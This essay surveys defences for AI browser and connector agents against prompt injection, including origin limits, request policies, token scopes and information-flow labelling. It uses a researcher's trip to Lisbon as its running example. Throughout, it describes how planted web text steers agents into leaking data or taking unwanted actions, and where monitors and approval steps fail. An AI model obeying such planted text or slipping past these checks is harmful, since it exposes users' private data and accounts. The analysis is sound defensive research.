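The best argument for these defences is that an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose a model follows the instructions in 1% of planted texts, a classifier misses 10% of those texts, and the user approves half of the harmful actions she sees. If these failures were independent, one attack in 2,000 would succeed. Even a much smaller improvement would help people who already use agents, and training requires no extra effort from them.

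The calculation is too optimistic when an attacker can choose his text. If he finds a wording that the classifier always misses and an action that the user always approves, the model's 1% is the only factor left in the calculation. A false claim about a rail strike might get past all three defences because it contains no command and gives both the agent and the researcher a sensible reason to change the flight.

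How much to rely on these defences therefore depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that reads public pages and compares hotel prices. The same rate is harder to accept for an agent that can read a company's personnel files and write to anyone, because a single successful attack can expose the files. For that agent, David C's advice to assume that an attacker controls the model's tools makes sense, even if the model did well in the latest system card.

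## How far does limiting the agent's reach and permissions help?

If an attacker can sometimes control what the model does, the harm depends on what the agent can reach at that moment. An agent with no access to the researcher's mailbox cannot leak her mail, however persuasive the planted text is. Software outside the model can enforce this limit, but the agents in the *GapLeak* test could break the rules they were given. Such limits stop attacks that need a service unrelated to the task. The trip to Lisbon is harder to protect because it involves both private mail and a public forum.

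### Giving up one of the three conditions

The simplest limit is to remove private data, untrusted content or outside communication, since Willison's kind of theft needs all three. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, meaning the work an agent does in a single working context, it should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input,
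- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems,
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs supervision from a person or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changes that send the attacker nothing, such as cancelling a flight.

Each version of the rule gives up part of the researcher's errand:

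| Properties kept | Meta's example | What the agent could do for the trip | What it could not do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that needs confirmation for every booking or payment | Read the mail, calendar and forum, and recommend a flight | Book the flight, post the question, write to the organisers |
| A and C | A research assistant in a browser without saved logins | Compare fares and read the forum | Find the dates in her mail, check her calendar, book through her account |
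| B and C | A coding agent that reads only material by trusted authors | Take the dates from a known sender's mail and write to the organisers | Read strangers' posts or mail |

The travel assistant comes closest to what she wants, but it depends on the same approval prompts that people tend to click through. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly and that supervision is a poor fit for some background tasks. The rule also does not prevent lesser harms. For example, an agent with only the first two properties can still give her a false phone number.

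Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session if the change breaks the chain from planted text to harm. For example, an agent could browse the internet first and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted text would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send data out. This works better for research tasks than for arranging travel. To arrange the trip, the researcher's agent has to pay the airline and write to the organisers after it has read her mail, and it can't ask about the last train until it knows when she lands.

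### How Chrome limits the sites an agent can use

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's design for letting Gemini operate web pages. For each task, a "gating function" selects the relevant origins and sorts them into two sets. The agent may receive content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. The design withholds everything else from the model, including frames from unlisted origins, so an unrelated advertisement in a frame on an airline's page would never enter the model's context.

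The gating function receives no untrusted web content. The planning model reads web pages and can propose new origins, but the function must approve each one before it is added. Text planted on a page therefore cannot directly influence whether the function approves the attacker's site.

A small calculation shows how much such sets could help. If an agent can read $R$ sites and write on $W$ of them, it can carry data from one site to another in

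$$W(R-1)$$

directions. For a user with 50 logged-in sites and an unrestricted agent, that is $50 \times 49 = 2{,}450$. With only the four services that the trip needs, it is 12, and making the calendar read-only would leave nine. The hidden text that sent Atlas from a newsletter page to the user's WhatsApp session would probably fail under this design, because signing up for a newsletter does not require WhatsApp.

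Chrome also has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects an action, the planning model receives feedback and tries another plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

This isolation also leaves the critic with less information to judge by. Posting a question on the forum serves the researcher's goal, so the critic would have to receive the text of the post to detect the booking code in it. Parker doesn't specify whether the metadata includes such text. If it does, an attacker might influence the critic through what the planning model writes, which may be why Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the critic "directly".

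A third check restricts the web addresses that the model generates. Chrome allows only known, public ones, using a fixed rule instead of a model's judgement. A version of the critic also examines moves to new origins, including those that a page starts by itself. The address rule should block ShadowLeak's method of adding stolen data to an address. ZombieAgent's method signalled data through the choice among prepared addresses. It might get past the rule if the prepared pages were already public and known, but the attacker's site would still have to pass the origin check.

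The first release implemented only part of the design. It tracked just the read-writable set, and Google planned to tune the system after seeing how it affected users' tasks. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported the launch of the feature, called auto browse, on 28 January and gave comparing airline and hotel prices for a family trip as an example of its use. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in January and February that Gemini read frames from other origins. This is the expected result if Chrome did not yet withhold those frames, although a gating function might also have classified their test frames as relevant.

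Google Cloud describes the same critic in auto browse and likewise aims to limit the agent to relevant origins. Google does not appear to have announced that Chrome now enforces the read-only set. Parker gives no attack success rates, so outsiders cannot easily measure the design's effect.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

A limit on origins is coarse. An agent that may write on the airline's site can search for flights there, but it can also buy and cancel them. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) try to allow some actions on a site and block others.

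The difficulty is that a browser agent acts through clicks, and a click at the same point on the screen can do quite different things on different pages. Blocking particular steps doesn't work well either. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to the site Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. ceLLMate therefore checks HTTP requests, the messages that the browser sends to a website's server when a click takes effect. It works as follows:

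1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to actions. On Amazon, for instance, one kind of request means "PlaceOrder".
2. The developers or another trusted party write policies for these actions, such as allowing orders up to a certain amount.
3. A language model selects the sites and policies that the user's task requires and fills in details such as the amount. It sees the user's request and the policies but no web content.
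4. The user confirms or changes the selection.
5. A browser extension blocks requests that the selected policies do not permit.

An agent limited to $50 per order could still spend more than $50 by placing two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one order.

Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. The models selected exactly the right policies in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of task. On 32 shopping tasks that also required details such as a price limit, they got both the policies and the details right 81% to 97% of the time. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. Other errors gave the agent unnecessary permissions or left out necessary ones.

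The researchers tested ceLLMate's blocking with two harmless tasks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, in which the user asked the agent to comment on a report or upvote it. They then ran 12 scripts that behaved like a fully compromised agent and tried, for example, to steal access keys or delete projects. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load, depending on the size of the sitemap.

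Meng and colleagues chose attacks that required forbidden actions, so the perfect score confirms that ceLLMate enforces its policies but doesn't measure how many real attacks it would stop. They acknowledge that it cannot prevent the misuse of a permitted action. For example, an agent allowed to comment on a report can still put a secret in the comment.

The researcher's request would probably not get past the third step. ceLLMate relies on the user to name the sites, and it grants no permissions for a request like "purchase a coffee maker". She asked for a flight without naming an airline, so she would have to choose one first, which is part of what she wanted the agent to do. The protection also depends on websites publishing complete sitemaps, so she is no safer than before where a sitemap is missing or wrong.

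### Controlling each element by its origin and function

INTACT, a system Iqbal proposed in October 2026, needs no cooperation from websites. It controls an agent using "web semantics", meaning what each element of a page is, what it can do and who put it there.

INTACT addresses a weakness in any defence that relies on frames or origins. Scripts from advertisers and other third parties often write content straight into the site's own page. The browser treats this content as the site's, so Chrome's rule for hiding frames would miss it. INTACT records which script created or changed each element. On 1,270 real pages, it attributed an average of 22.7% of elements to third parties, compared with 10% under the browser's standard attribution.

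INTACT also limits what the model sees. It selects the part of the page that seems relevant, then shows the model one element at a time. The model also sees the user's request and a log of earlier operations, but no text from other elements, and it can act only on the element it is shown. Ordinary software then checks whether the element supports the action. For example, a plain paragraph can't be clicked, whatever its text says. The software also asks the user before acting on any third-party element.

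In the main test, Iqbal planted one attack on each of 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey planted instructions. A conventional planner, which read the whole page, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planner, and these could at most trigger a request for the user's consent.

In 132 of the 140 attacks that got through, the agent was asked to use the attacker's own element, most often a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. The user would have to recognise these attacks when prompted, but she would see few other prompts, since 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks required none for third-party elements.

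INTACT's planner took a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running model calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version. The loss of usefulness is less certain. A model acting as judge identified 40 tasks, or 3.7%, in which only the conventional planner had selected suitable elements. But its judgments were inconclusive for about a third of each planner's plans, and the software never carried out any of the plans, so the real loss could be larger. INTACT's planner also can't compare values across elements, so it is poorly suited to finding the cheapest of several fares.

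In the Lisbon errand, INTACT would count the planted reply as the forum's content, not a third party's, because the forum's own server delivers ordinary users' posts. Showing elements separately would still keep the reply's text away from the decision about what to type in the question box. However, Iqbal excludes attacks that span several pages, and the theft of the booking code spans two websites.

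### Narrower access to accounts

Connectors allow another kind of limit, through the scopes of their tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, sets out how an agent can start with few permissions and add others later. Suppose that the researcher's agent has a token for reading her calendar and now wants to enter the flight:

1. The calendar's server refuses the request and names the missing scope, in this case permission to write.
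2. The agent's software asks for a new token that includes this scope, and she approves it.
3. The software sends the request again.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this incremental consent in its November 2025 revision. It should help when a read-only connector gains new functions, as 21 did in PromptArmor's survey, if the server requires a separate scope for the new functions.

However, the permissions accumulate. When the software asks for a new scope, under the rules it should also request all its earlier scopes again, so that earlier functions keep working. If the agent reads the planted reply after entering the flight, it still has permission to change the calendar. Reading the forum before asking for more permissions would be safer, where the task allows it.

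Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens to reduce the damage if someone steals one. Short-lived tokens do little against prompt injection, since the attacker misleads an agent that already holds a valid token. Software can also use a refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires, which gives an attacker more time. The Agentic AI Foundation considers refresh tokens particularly important for agents that keep working long after the user's request.

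Narrow scopes are more useful here than short lifetimes. In the GitHub theft that Invariant Labs described, a token limited to the public project would have kept the agent out of the private ones. But the service has to offer such a token. If a mail service lets an agent read either everything or nothing, the agent cannot be limited to messages about the conference. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

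In a browser, the user can instead give the agent a separate session in which she isn't logged in. One agent could read the forum and compare fares in that session, while another, with access to her accounts, makes the booking. The planted reply would then reach an agent with no private data beyond what she put in the request.

But the first agent has to pass on what it found. If it sends the second agent a free-form summary, the summary may include the planted instruction, much as a support ticket's text spread between ServiceNow's agents. A choice from a fixed list, such as "train", "bus" or "taxi", cannot contain an instruction, though it can still be false advice. Posting the question would also require her forum account, which the logged-out agent does not have.

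Products can also restrict whole categories of websites. Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, which it identifies from a fixed list. Blocking these sites would be stricter and would avoid another prompt. Neither rule protects sensitive facts stored elsewhere, such as the researcher's hospital visit in her calendar or the last digits of her card on the airline's site.

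### What can still pass between permitted services

Suppose that all these limits are in place when the researcher sends her request. The agent needs her mail, calendar, airline account and forum account, so a correct gating function admits all four. The forum has to be writable because she told the agent to ask a question there. The theft of the booking code can then succeed without any forbidden access:

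| Limit | Why the theft can still succeed |
|---|---|
| Rule of Two | The errand needs all three properties, so the outcome depends on whoever checks the post |
| Chrome's origin sets | The airline and the forum are both relevant, and the agent may write on the forum |
| ceLLMate | The policy permits a forum post and does not examine where its content came from |
| INTACT | The attack carries data between two websites, while the design covers one page at a time |
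| Narrow tokens | The tokens for her mail and calendar do not control what the agent types into the forum |

Chrome's critic might notice something wrong with the post, but that again depends on a model's judgement.

A ban on every transfer between services would stop many tasks besides this errand. In MicroNet, 22 of the 56 ordinary tasks require data to move between origins. Zverev and colleagues also tested SOPGuard, a defence by Wang and colleagues that asks for approval of unauthorised transfers between origins. When the attacker could choose the model's response to planted text, between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. This is partly because SOPGuard tracks only origins, so it misses leaks within a single site and harmful actions that planted text triggers without moving data between sites.

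A separate rule for each pair of services would be more precise, but it would fail on the forum question too. To ask whether the last train waits, the agent has to reveal roughly when the flight lands, which it learns from the same airline page that shows the booking code. A rule that lets data pass from the airline to the forum would let the agent post the booking code as well as the landing time, and a rule that forbids it would block the question. Allowing only the landing time would require software to track each piece of data after the agent has read it.

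## Can software track where each piece of data may go?

With information-flow control, software labels each piece of data with who may have it, carries the labels along as the agent copies or combines the data, and checks them before an action. This can let the landing time reach the forum while holding back the booking code. The method is fifty years old, but it is hard to apply to agents because a language model mixes everything in its context and nobody can tell exactly which parts it used.

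### How labels combine

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave the method its mathematical form. In the model, processes move data between storage objects such as files, and security classes serve as labels. A relation specifies which classes of data may flow to which other classes, and an operator gives the class that results when data from two classes is combined. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have one least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both.

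For confidentiality, the label can be a reader set, which lists everyone who may receive the data. Suppose the researcher could set the reader sets for her trip herself:

| Data | Reader set |
|---|---|
| Name and dates of the conference | Everyone |
| Arrival time | Researcher, airline, organisers |
| Acceptance letter | Researcher, organisers |
| Booking code | Researcher, airline |
| Hospital visit | Researcher |

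If $R(x)$ is the reader set of $x$, a message made from $x$ and $y$ gets the readers that both have in common:

$$R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

Each recipient of a message must have permission to read every part of it. A message that combines the arrival time with a line from the acceptance letter may go to the organisers but not to the airline. If the agent adds the booking code, only the researcher may read the message, because only she may read all three parts. Adding the name of the conference doesn't change who may read the message, since everyone may read that name.

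Integrity labels work in the opposite direction. A piece of data is trusted or untrusted, and one untrusted part makes the whole untrusted.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply both kinds of label to agents with two rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if everything that influenced it is trusted, and it may send data only if every recipient is in the data's reader set. Because they cannot follow labels exactly through a language model, they give its output the combined label of everything in its context. This is safe but crude, because once the researcher's agent has read her calendar and the forum thread, every sentence it writes counts as untrusted and readable only by her, even a question about trains.

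### One model plans and another reads

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models to get around this problem. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never sees untrusted text. An isolated model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can't act on anything written there. The planning model refers to hidden content by a variable name, so it can pass the content along without reading it.

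*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names two systems that use this pattern: CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and FIDES, by Costa and colleagues. Both keep untrusted text out of the planning model's context, so the model can keep acting after the agent has fetched a stranger's email. Both also check labels before an action.

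The split protects the plan better than the values used in it. If the isolated model extracts the last train's departure time, planted text can't add a payment to the plan, but it can change the time. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) calls this a known limitation, which CaMeL and FIDES address with user confirmation and rules for particular actions.

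FIDES hides a tool result only if showing it would make the context's label stricter. Suppose the researcher asks her agent to add the speakers' rehearsal to her calendar if the organisers' letter mentions one:

1. The mail connector returns the letter. Its text is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks the isolated model whether the letter mentions a rehearsal, and permits only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
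3. The planning model reads the answer.
4. If it is "yes", the isolated model copies the date and time into a second variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar without seeing its content.

In step 3, the planning model does receive an answer that the letter's author could have influenced. But a yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, so Costa and colleagues record each answer's type in its label. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text. A false date could still end up in her calendar.

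### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its label checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on.

In the test that produced that zero, the FIDES team labelled a data field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels could not miss the place where an attack would arrive. The team also corrected the benchmark's count of successful attacks by hand, which removed three recorded against FIDES with checks. Across the systems tested, some of the discounted attacks had altered a text without changing the agent's actions or breaking confidentiality, but the researcher might still mind an altered message to the organisers.

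The checks also stopped many ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks, but about 34 points less than an ordinary agent without them. Some of this loss is intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. In other tasks, GPT-4o confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the tasks in the travel environment, up from 41%. Both models are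 now old, so current ones may lose less.

### Tracking origins with SOPGuard

FIDES depends on tools that return labelled data, such as an email with known recipients. A web page comes with little more than its origin, and SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, uses just that. It has five components:

1. A label database stores each piece of data that the agent has read or produced, with its origins and the earlier entries it came from.
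2. Labelling records the page's origin whenever the agent reads a page.
3. Label propagation covers new data, such as an average of several prices. The model itself identifies the earlier entries it used, and the new entry inherits all their origins.
4. Detection compares those origins with the origin of the page where the agent is about to write.
5. User confirmation holds the write action, if any origin differs, until the user approves or denies it.

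The third component prevents excessive warnings. If every new text inherited the origins of all the pages the agent had visited, almost any write after the agent visited a second site would trigger a warning. But the component relies on the model to identify which origins it used. Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with human judgements by dividing the number of origins in both sets by the number in at least one. If a text came from the airline and the mailbox and the model identified only the airline, the score would be 0.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 with two to ten origins, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower.

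An attacker can target this step with text that makes the model attribute the data to the wrong page. In 100 test cases, such text raised the rate of successful thefts only slightly, even when software refined it over many attempts. The text has to make the model both write the data and misreport where it came from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger versions may exist.

SOPGuard reduced violations on SOPBench to zero, including the summaries that had leaked the contents of a frame in every run. However, the researchers don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so zero violations means that no transfer got past without a warning. The test didn't measure how often real users would approve a harmful transfer. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, depending on the benchmark and model, and the researchers found no statistically detectable loss of usefulness.

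They also tested five detectors that look for planted text on the page, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site. SOPGuard doesn't have to judge wording this way, but it would still treat the landing time and the booking code alike.

### Labels on parts of a page

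Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), by Nikolić and colleagues, separates trusted from untrusted text within a single origin. A website's operator marks the parts of each page that hold text it can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments, and software replaces them with placeholders before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs information from a hidden part, an isolated model answers with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. Between 15 and 30 marking rules were enough for each of three real sites.

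On ten purpose-built websites, agents with UCM completed about as many tasks as agents without it but cost 5% to 84% more. In a separate test, none of the planted instructions succeeded. But on GitLab, UCM's agents could not answer questions such as what feature a user was requesting until the researchers let the isolated model return text that the user had approved. UCM does not protect confidential data, and it can still let a false number through.

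SPIDES adds labels for confidentiality and tracks what the planning model has seen. The user keeps a list of websites whose operators she trusts, which should include every site where she has an account. Those operators label the elements of their pages, and SPIDES treats content from all other sites as untrusted and public. Zverev and colleagues illustrate this with a shop page containing a product's price, a customer review and the last digits of a saved card. The agent sees the price, but it sees `[var_2]` instead of the review and `[var_3]` instead of the card digits.

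Let $I_{\text{ctx}}$ and $R_{\text{ctx}}$ be the integrity and the reader set of the agent's context, which starts out trusted and public. SPIDES hides an element with integrity $I$ and readers $R$ if

$$(I_{\text{ctx}} = \text{Trusted} \;\text{and}\; I = \text{Untrusted}) \quad\text{or}\quad R_{\text{ctx}} \not\subseteq R$$

The system hides any value that would make the context's label stricter. The agent can pass a hidden value to an isolated model, whose answer also stays hidden, or read the value itself and accept the stricter label for the rest of the task. If it reads the card digits, for example, only the user and the shop may read the context from then on.

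Two rules then apply to actions. The trusted-action rule, $P_T$, holds if neither the context nor the data in the action contains anything untrusted. The permitted-flow rule, $P_F$, holds if the site receiving the data is in the reader sets of the context and of every hidden value the agent passes along.

| Action | Condition |
|---|---|
| Observing the page | Always allowed |
| Typing or choosing an option without submitting | $P_T$ or $P_F$ |
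| Clicking, submitting or opening a page on a trusted site | $P_T$ |
| The same actions on any other site | $P_T$ or $P_F$ |
| Running code in the browser | Always blocked |

If an action fails its condition, SPIDES asks the user for approval. As long as nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, SPIDES lets it send private data to a site outside the data's reader set, because it assumes that the transfer serves the user's request.

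### An allowed action and a blocked one

Suppose that the airline and the forum both label their pages, and that the researcher trusts both. Her agent has booked the flight and now asks its question without opening the thread:

1. It opens the landing time on the airline's page. The context is still trusted, but only the researcher and the airline are in its reader set.
2. It goes to the forum, where SPIDES hides the strangers' posts.
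3. It types, "Does the last train wait for a flight that lands at 23:10?" The forum isn't in the reader set, so $P_F$ fails. $P_T$ holds because the agent has seen nothing untrusted, and typing needs only one of the two.
4. It clicks the button to post the question, which requires $P_T$. The question appears without any request for approval.

If the agent opens the planted reply before step 3, typing into the forum's page would break both rules, so the researcher is asked for approval before the landing time reaches the page. Clicking the post button would need her approval too. The same rules should cover ZombieAgent's trick of signalling data through the choice of web address. After reading private mail and an email from a stranger, the agent would need approval to open any address on the attacker's site, whatever the address contained.

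Zverev and colleagues trace a blocked action in MicroNet. A direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile:

1. The agent reads the message, which makes its context untrusted.
2. It types the email address into the profile. The address and the profile belong to the same site, so $P_F$ holds and SPIDES allows the typing.
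3. It tries to click "Save changes". This click requires $P_T$, which fails, so nothing becomes public without the user's approval.

SPIDES stopped this attack in all 25 runs. With SOPGuard, the attack succeeded in all 25 runs and triggered no warnings, because the data never left its origin.

### The comparison on MicroNet

Zverev and colleagues ran all 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks on MicroNet's mock websites five times with each of five models. The table combines their results for the two kinds of ordinary task into one completion rate.

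| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SOPGuard | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks that succeeded, SOPGuard | Attacks that succeeded, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 86% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 77% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 67% | 53% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 69% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 82% | 73% | 0% |

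With SPIDES, the models completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the tasks. It lowered the completion rate of three models by 5 to 11 percentage points but raised that of Claude Opus 5.5. Masking hid login details and similar material that would otherwise have triggered the provider's safety filters.

SOPGuard does much worse on MicroNet than on SOPBench, mostly because the benchmarks count different attacks. SOPBench counts only data that moves to another origin. Of MicroNet's 56 attacks, 28 aim at an action in the user's account, 11 leak data within one origin, and 17 are the kind SOPGuard was built to stop. A defence could stop all 17 and still fail against the other 70%. MicroNet's test is also harsher because it assumes that the model obeys any planted instruction it reads.

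SOPGuard asked for 0.22 approvals per completed task on average, compared with 1.84 for SPIDES, because it checks less. When Zverev and colleagues made every defence ask often enough to give SPIDES's guarantees, SPIDES generally completed the most tasks for a small number of approvals. But anyone using the two systems as designed would see about eight times as many requests from SPIDES, which risks warning fatigue.

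A version of UCM that Zverev and colleagues call UCM+, whose isolated model could return hidden free text, also stopped every attack without asking for approval. It completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model because its planning model could not open a hidden value when the next step depended on it. In this benchmark, masking was therefore enough to stop the attacks, and the approvals in SPIDES mainly helped the agent complete more tasks. The original UCM stopped all the planted instructions but let through 43% to 63% of the six data injection attacks.

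### Is restoring the same-origin policy the right aim?

Wang and colleagues see the agent as a new automated channel between origins, so they think the browser's old boundary should apply to it, with the user deciding on exceptions. Zverev and colleagues reply that this boundary is neither sufficient nor necessary. The leaked recovery address supports their claim that it is insufficient. To show that it is unnecessary, they describe a task in which the agent finds a product on a deals website and looks it up in a shopping search engine to check the discount. SOPGuard asked for approval over the product name in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. SPIDES asked for approval in only four runs, and for other reasons.

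The second position better explains what can go wrong, because an origin is a poor guide to who should receive a piece of data.

But SOPGuard has two advantages over SPIDES. It works on any website today, because the browser already tracks every origin, whereas SPIDES needs operators to label their pages. SOPGuard also catches some of the agent's own mistakes that SPIDES lets through. Suppose no untrusted content has influenced the agent, but it types "hospital appointment on Tuesday" into the airline's comment field. $P_T$ holds, so SPIDES allows this. SOPGuard would stop and ask the user, because the text came from the calendar. However, it would also ask about her travel dates, and because its warning is built around the names of the two sites, it would look much the same in both cases.

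### What the guarantee assumes

Zverev and colleagues claim that SPIDES prevents attacks "by design", whichever model the agent uses. This is a stronger claim than reporting a low attack rate, and it is true only if several other conditions are met.

SPIDES relies on operators to label their pages honestly and correctly. On a trusted site, it treats an element without a label as trusted and public. If a shop adds a new review section and forgets to label it, the agent treats text that an attacker plants there as the shop's own. An operator could also list an advertising partner as an authorised reader of its customers' data.

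Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a language model could label the untrusted elements of a page from its structure, without seeing its text. The model found every group of untrusted elements on Reddit, but missed about 7% on Booking and 10% on GitLab. That is good for an automatic method, but an attacker needs only one unlabelled place to post.

The user's list of trusted sites must also be correct. If she leaves out a site where she has an account, SPIDES treats her private data there as public and applies the looser rule to purchases. If she adds a dishonest site, its operator can mark an attacker's text as trusted. An agent that searches for the cheapest flight will often come across airlines not yet on the list.

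The tests also assumed an ideal approver, who accepts every request in an ordinary task and refuses every request that an attacker has influenced. For data injection, this approver was another language model with access to the attacker's text. The researcher would have to decide without that information. If a false post about the last train led her agent to choose an earlier flight, SPIDES would ask her before the payment, and she would probably approve it. Approval requests would be common, since the agents opened between one and three hidden values per task on average.

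Finally, the same team built the system and the benchmark. MicroNet supplies correct labels for every element, SPIDES enforces those labels, and an attack that breaks the rules they express counts as a success. A score of zero therefore confirms that the software follows its rules, as ceLLMate's perfect score did, but is little evidence of how well it would work with labels written by other people. Four of the seven authors also worked on FIDES, and Zverev worked on UCM. The code and data are public, so others can check the comparison, but independent tests on real websites would be better evidence.

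### What labels cannot stop

Labels do not correct mistakes in trusted data. If the organisers' website gives the wrong date, the agent books the wrong flight without breaking any rule. Labels also do not limit the agent to sharing only what the task needs. In an untainted context, SPIDES would let it send the organisers the booking code, the fare and the card digits along with the arrival time, a kind of over-exposure that happens without any attacker.

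The reader sets in SPIDES contain websites rather than people. An email to the organisers and an email to a stranger both go through the same webmail site, so $P_F$ treats them alike, and only $P_T$ can block a forged message. Connectors make it possible to check the recipient, because a mail function receives the address separately. In FIDES, a reader set can list the people on an email, and the software can compare that list with the recipients' addresses before sending.

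An agent's actions can reveal information even when the data it sends does not. Costa and colleagues prove only that FIDES controls direct flows, and their model leaves out timing. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something. If the agent abandons a flight search right after checking the researcher's calendar, the airline can guess that she is busy that day, even though it received no calendar data. Blocking these indirect flows as well would mean forbidding almost any outside action once the agent had read something private, which would rule out most of the researcher's errand because it starts with her mail.
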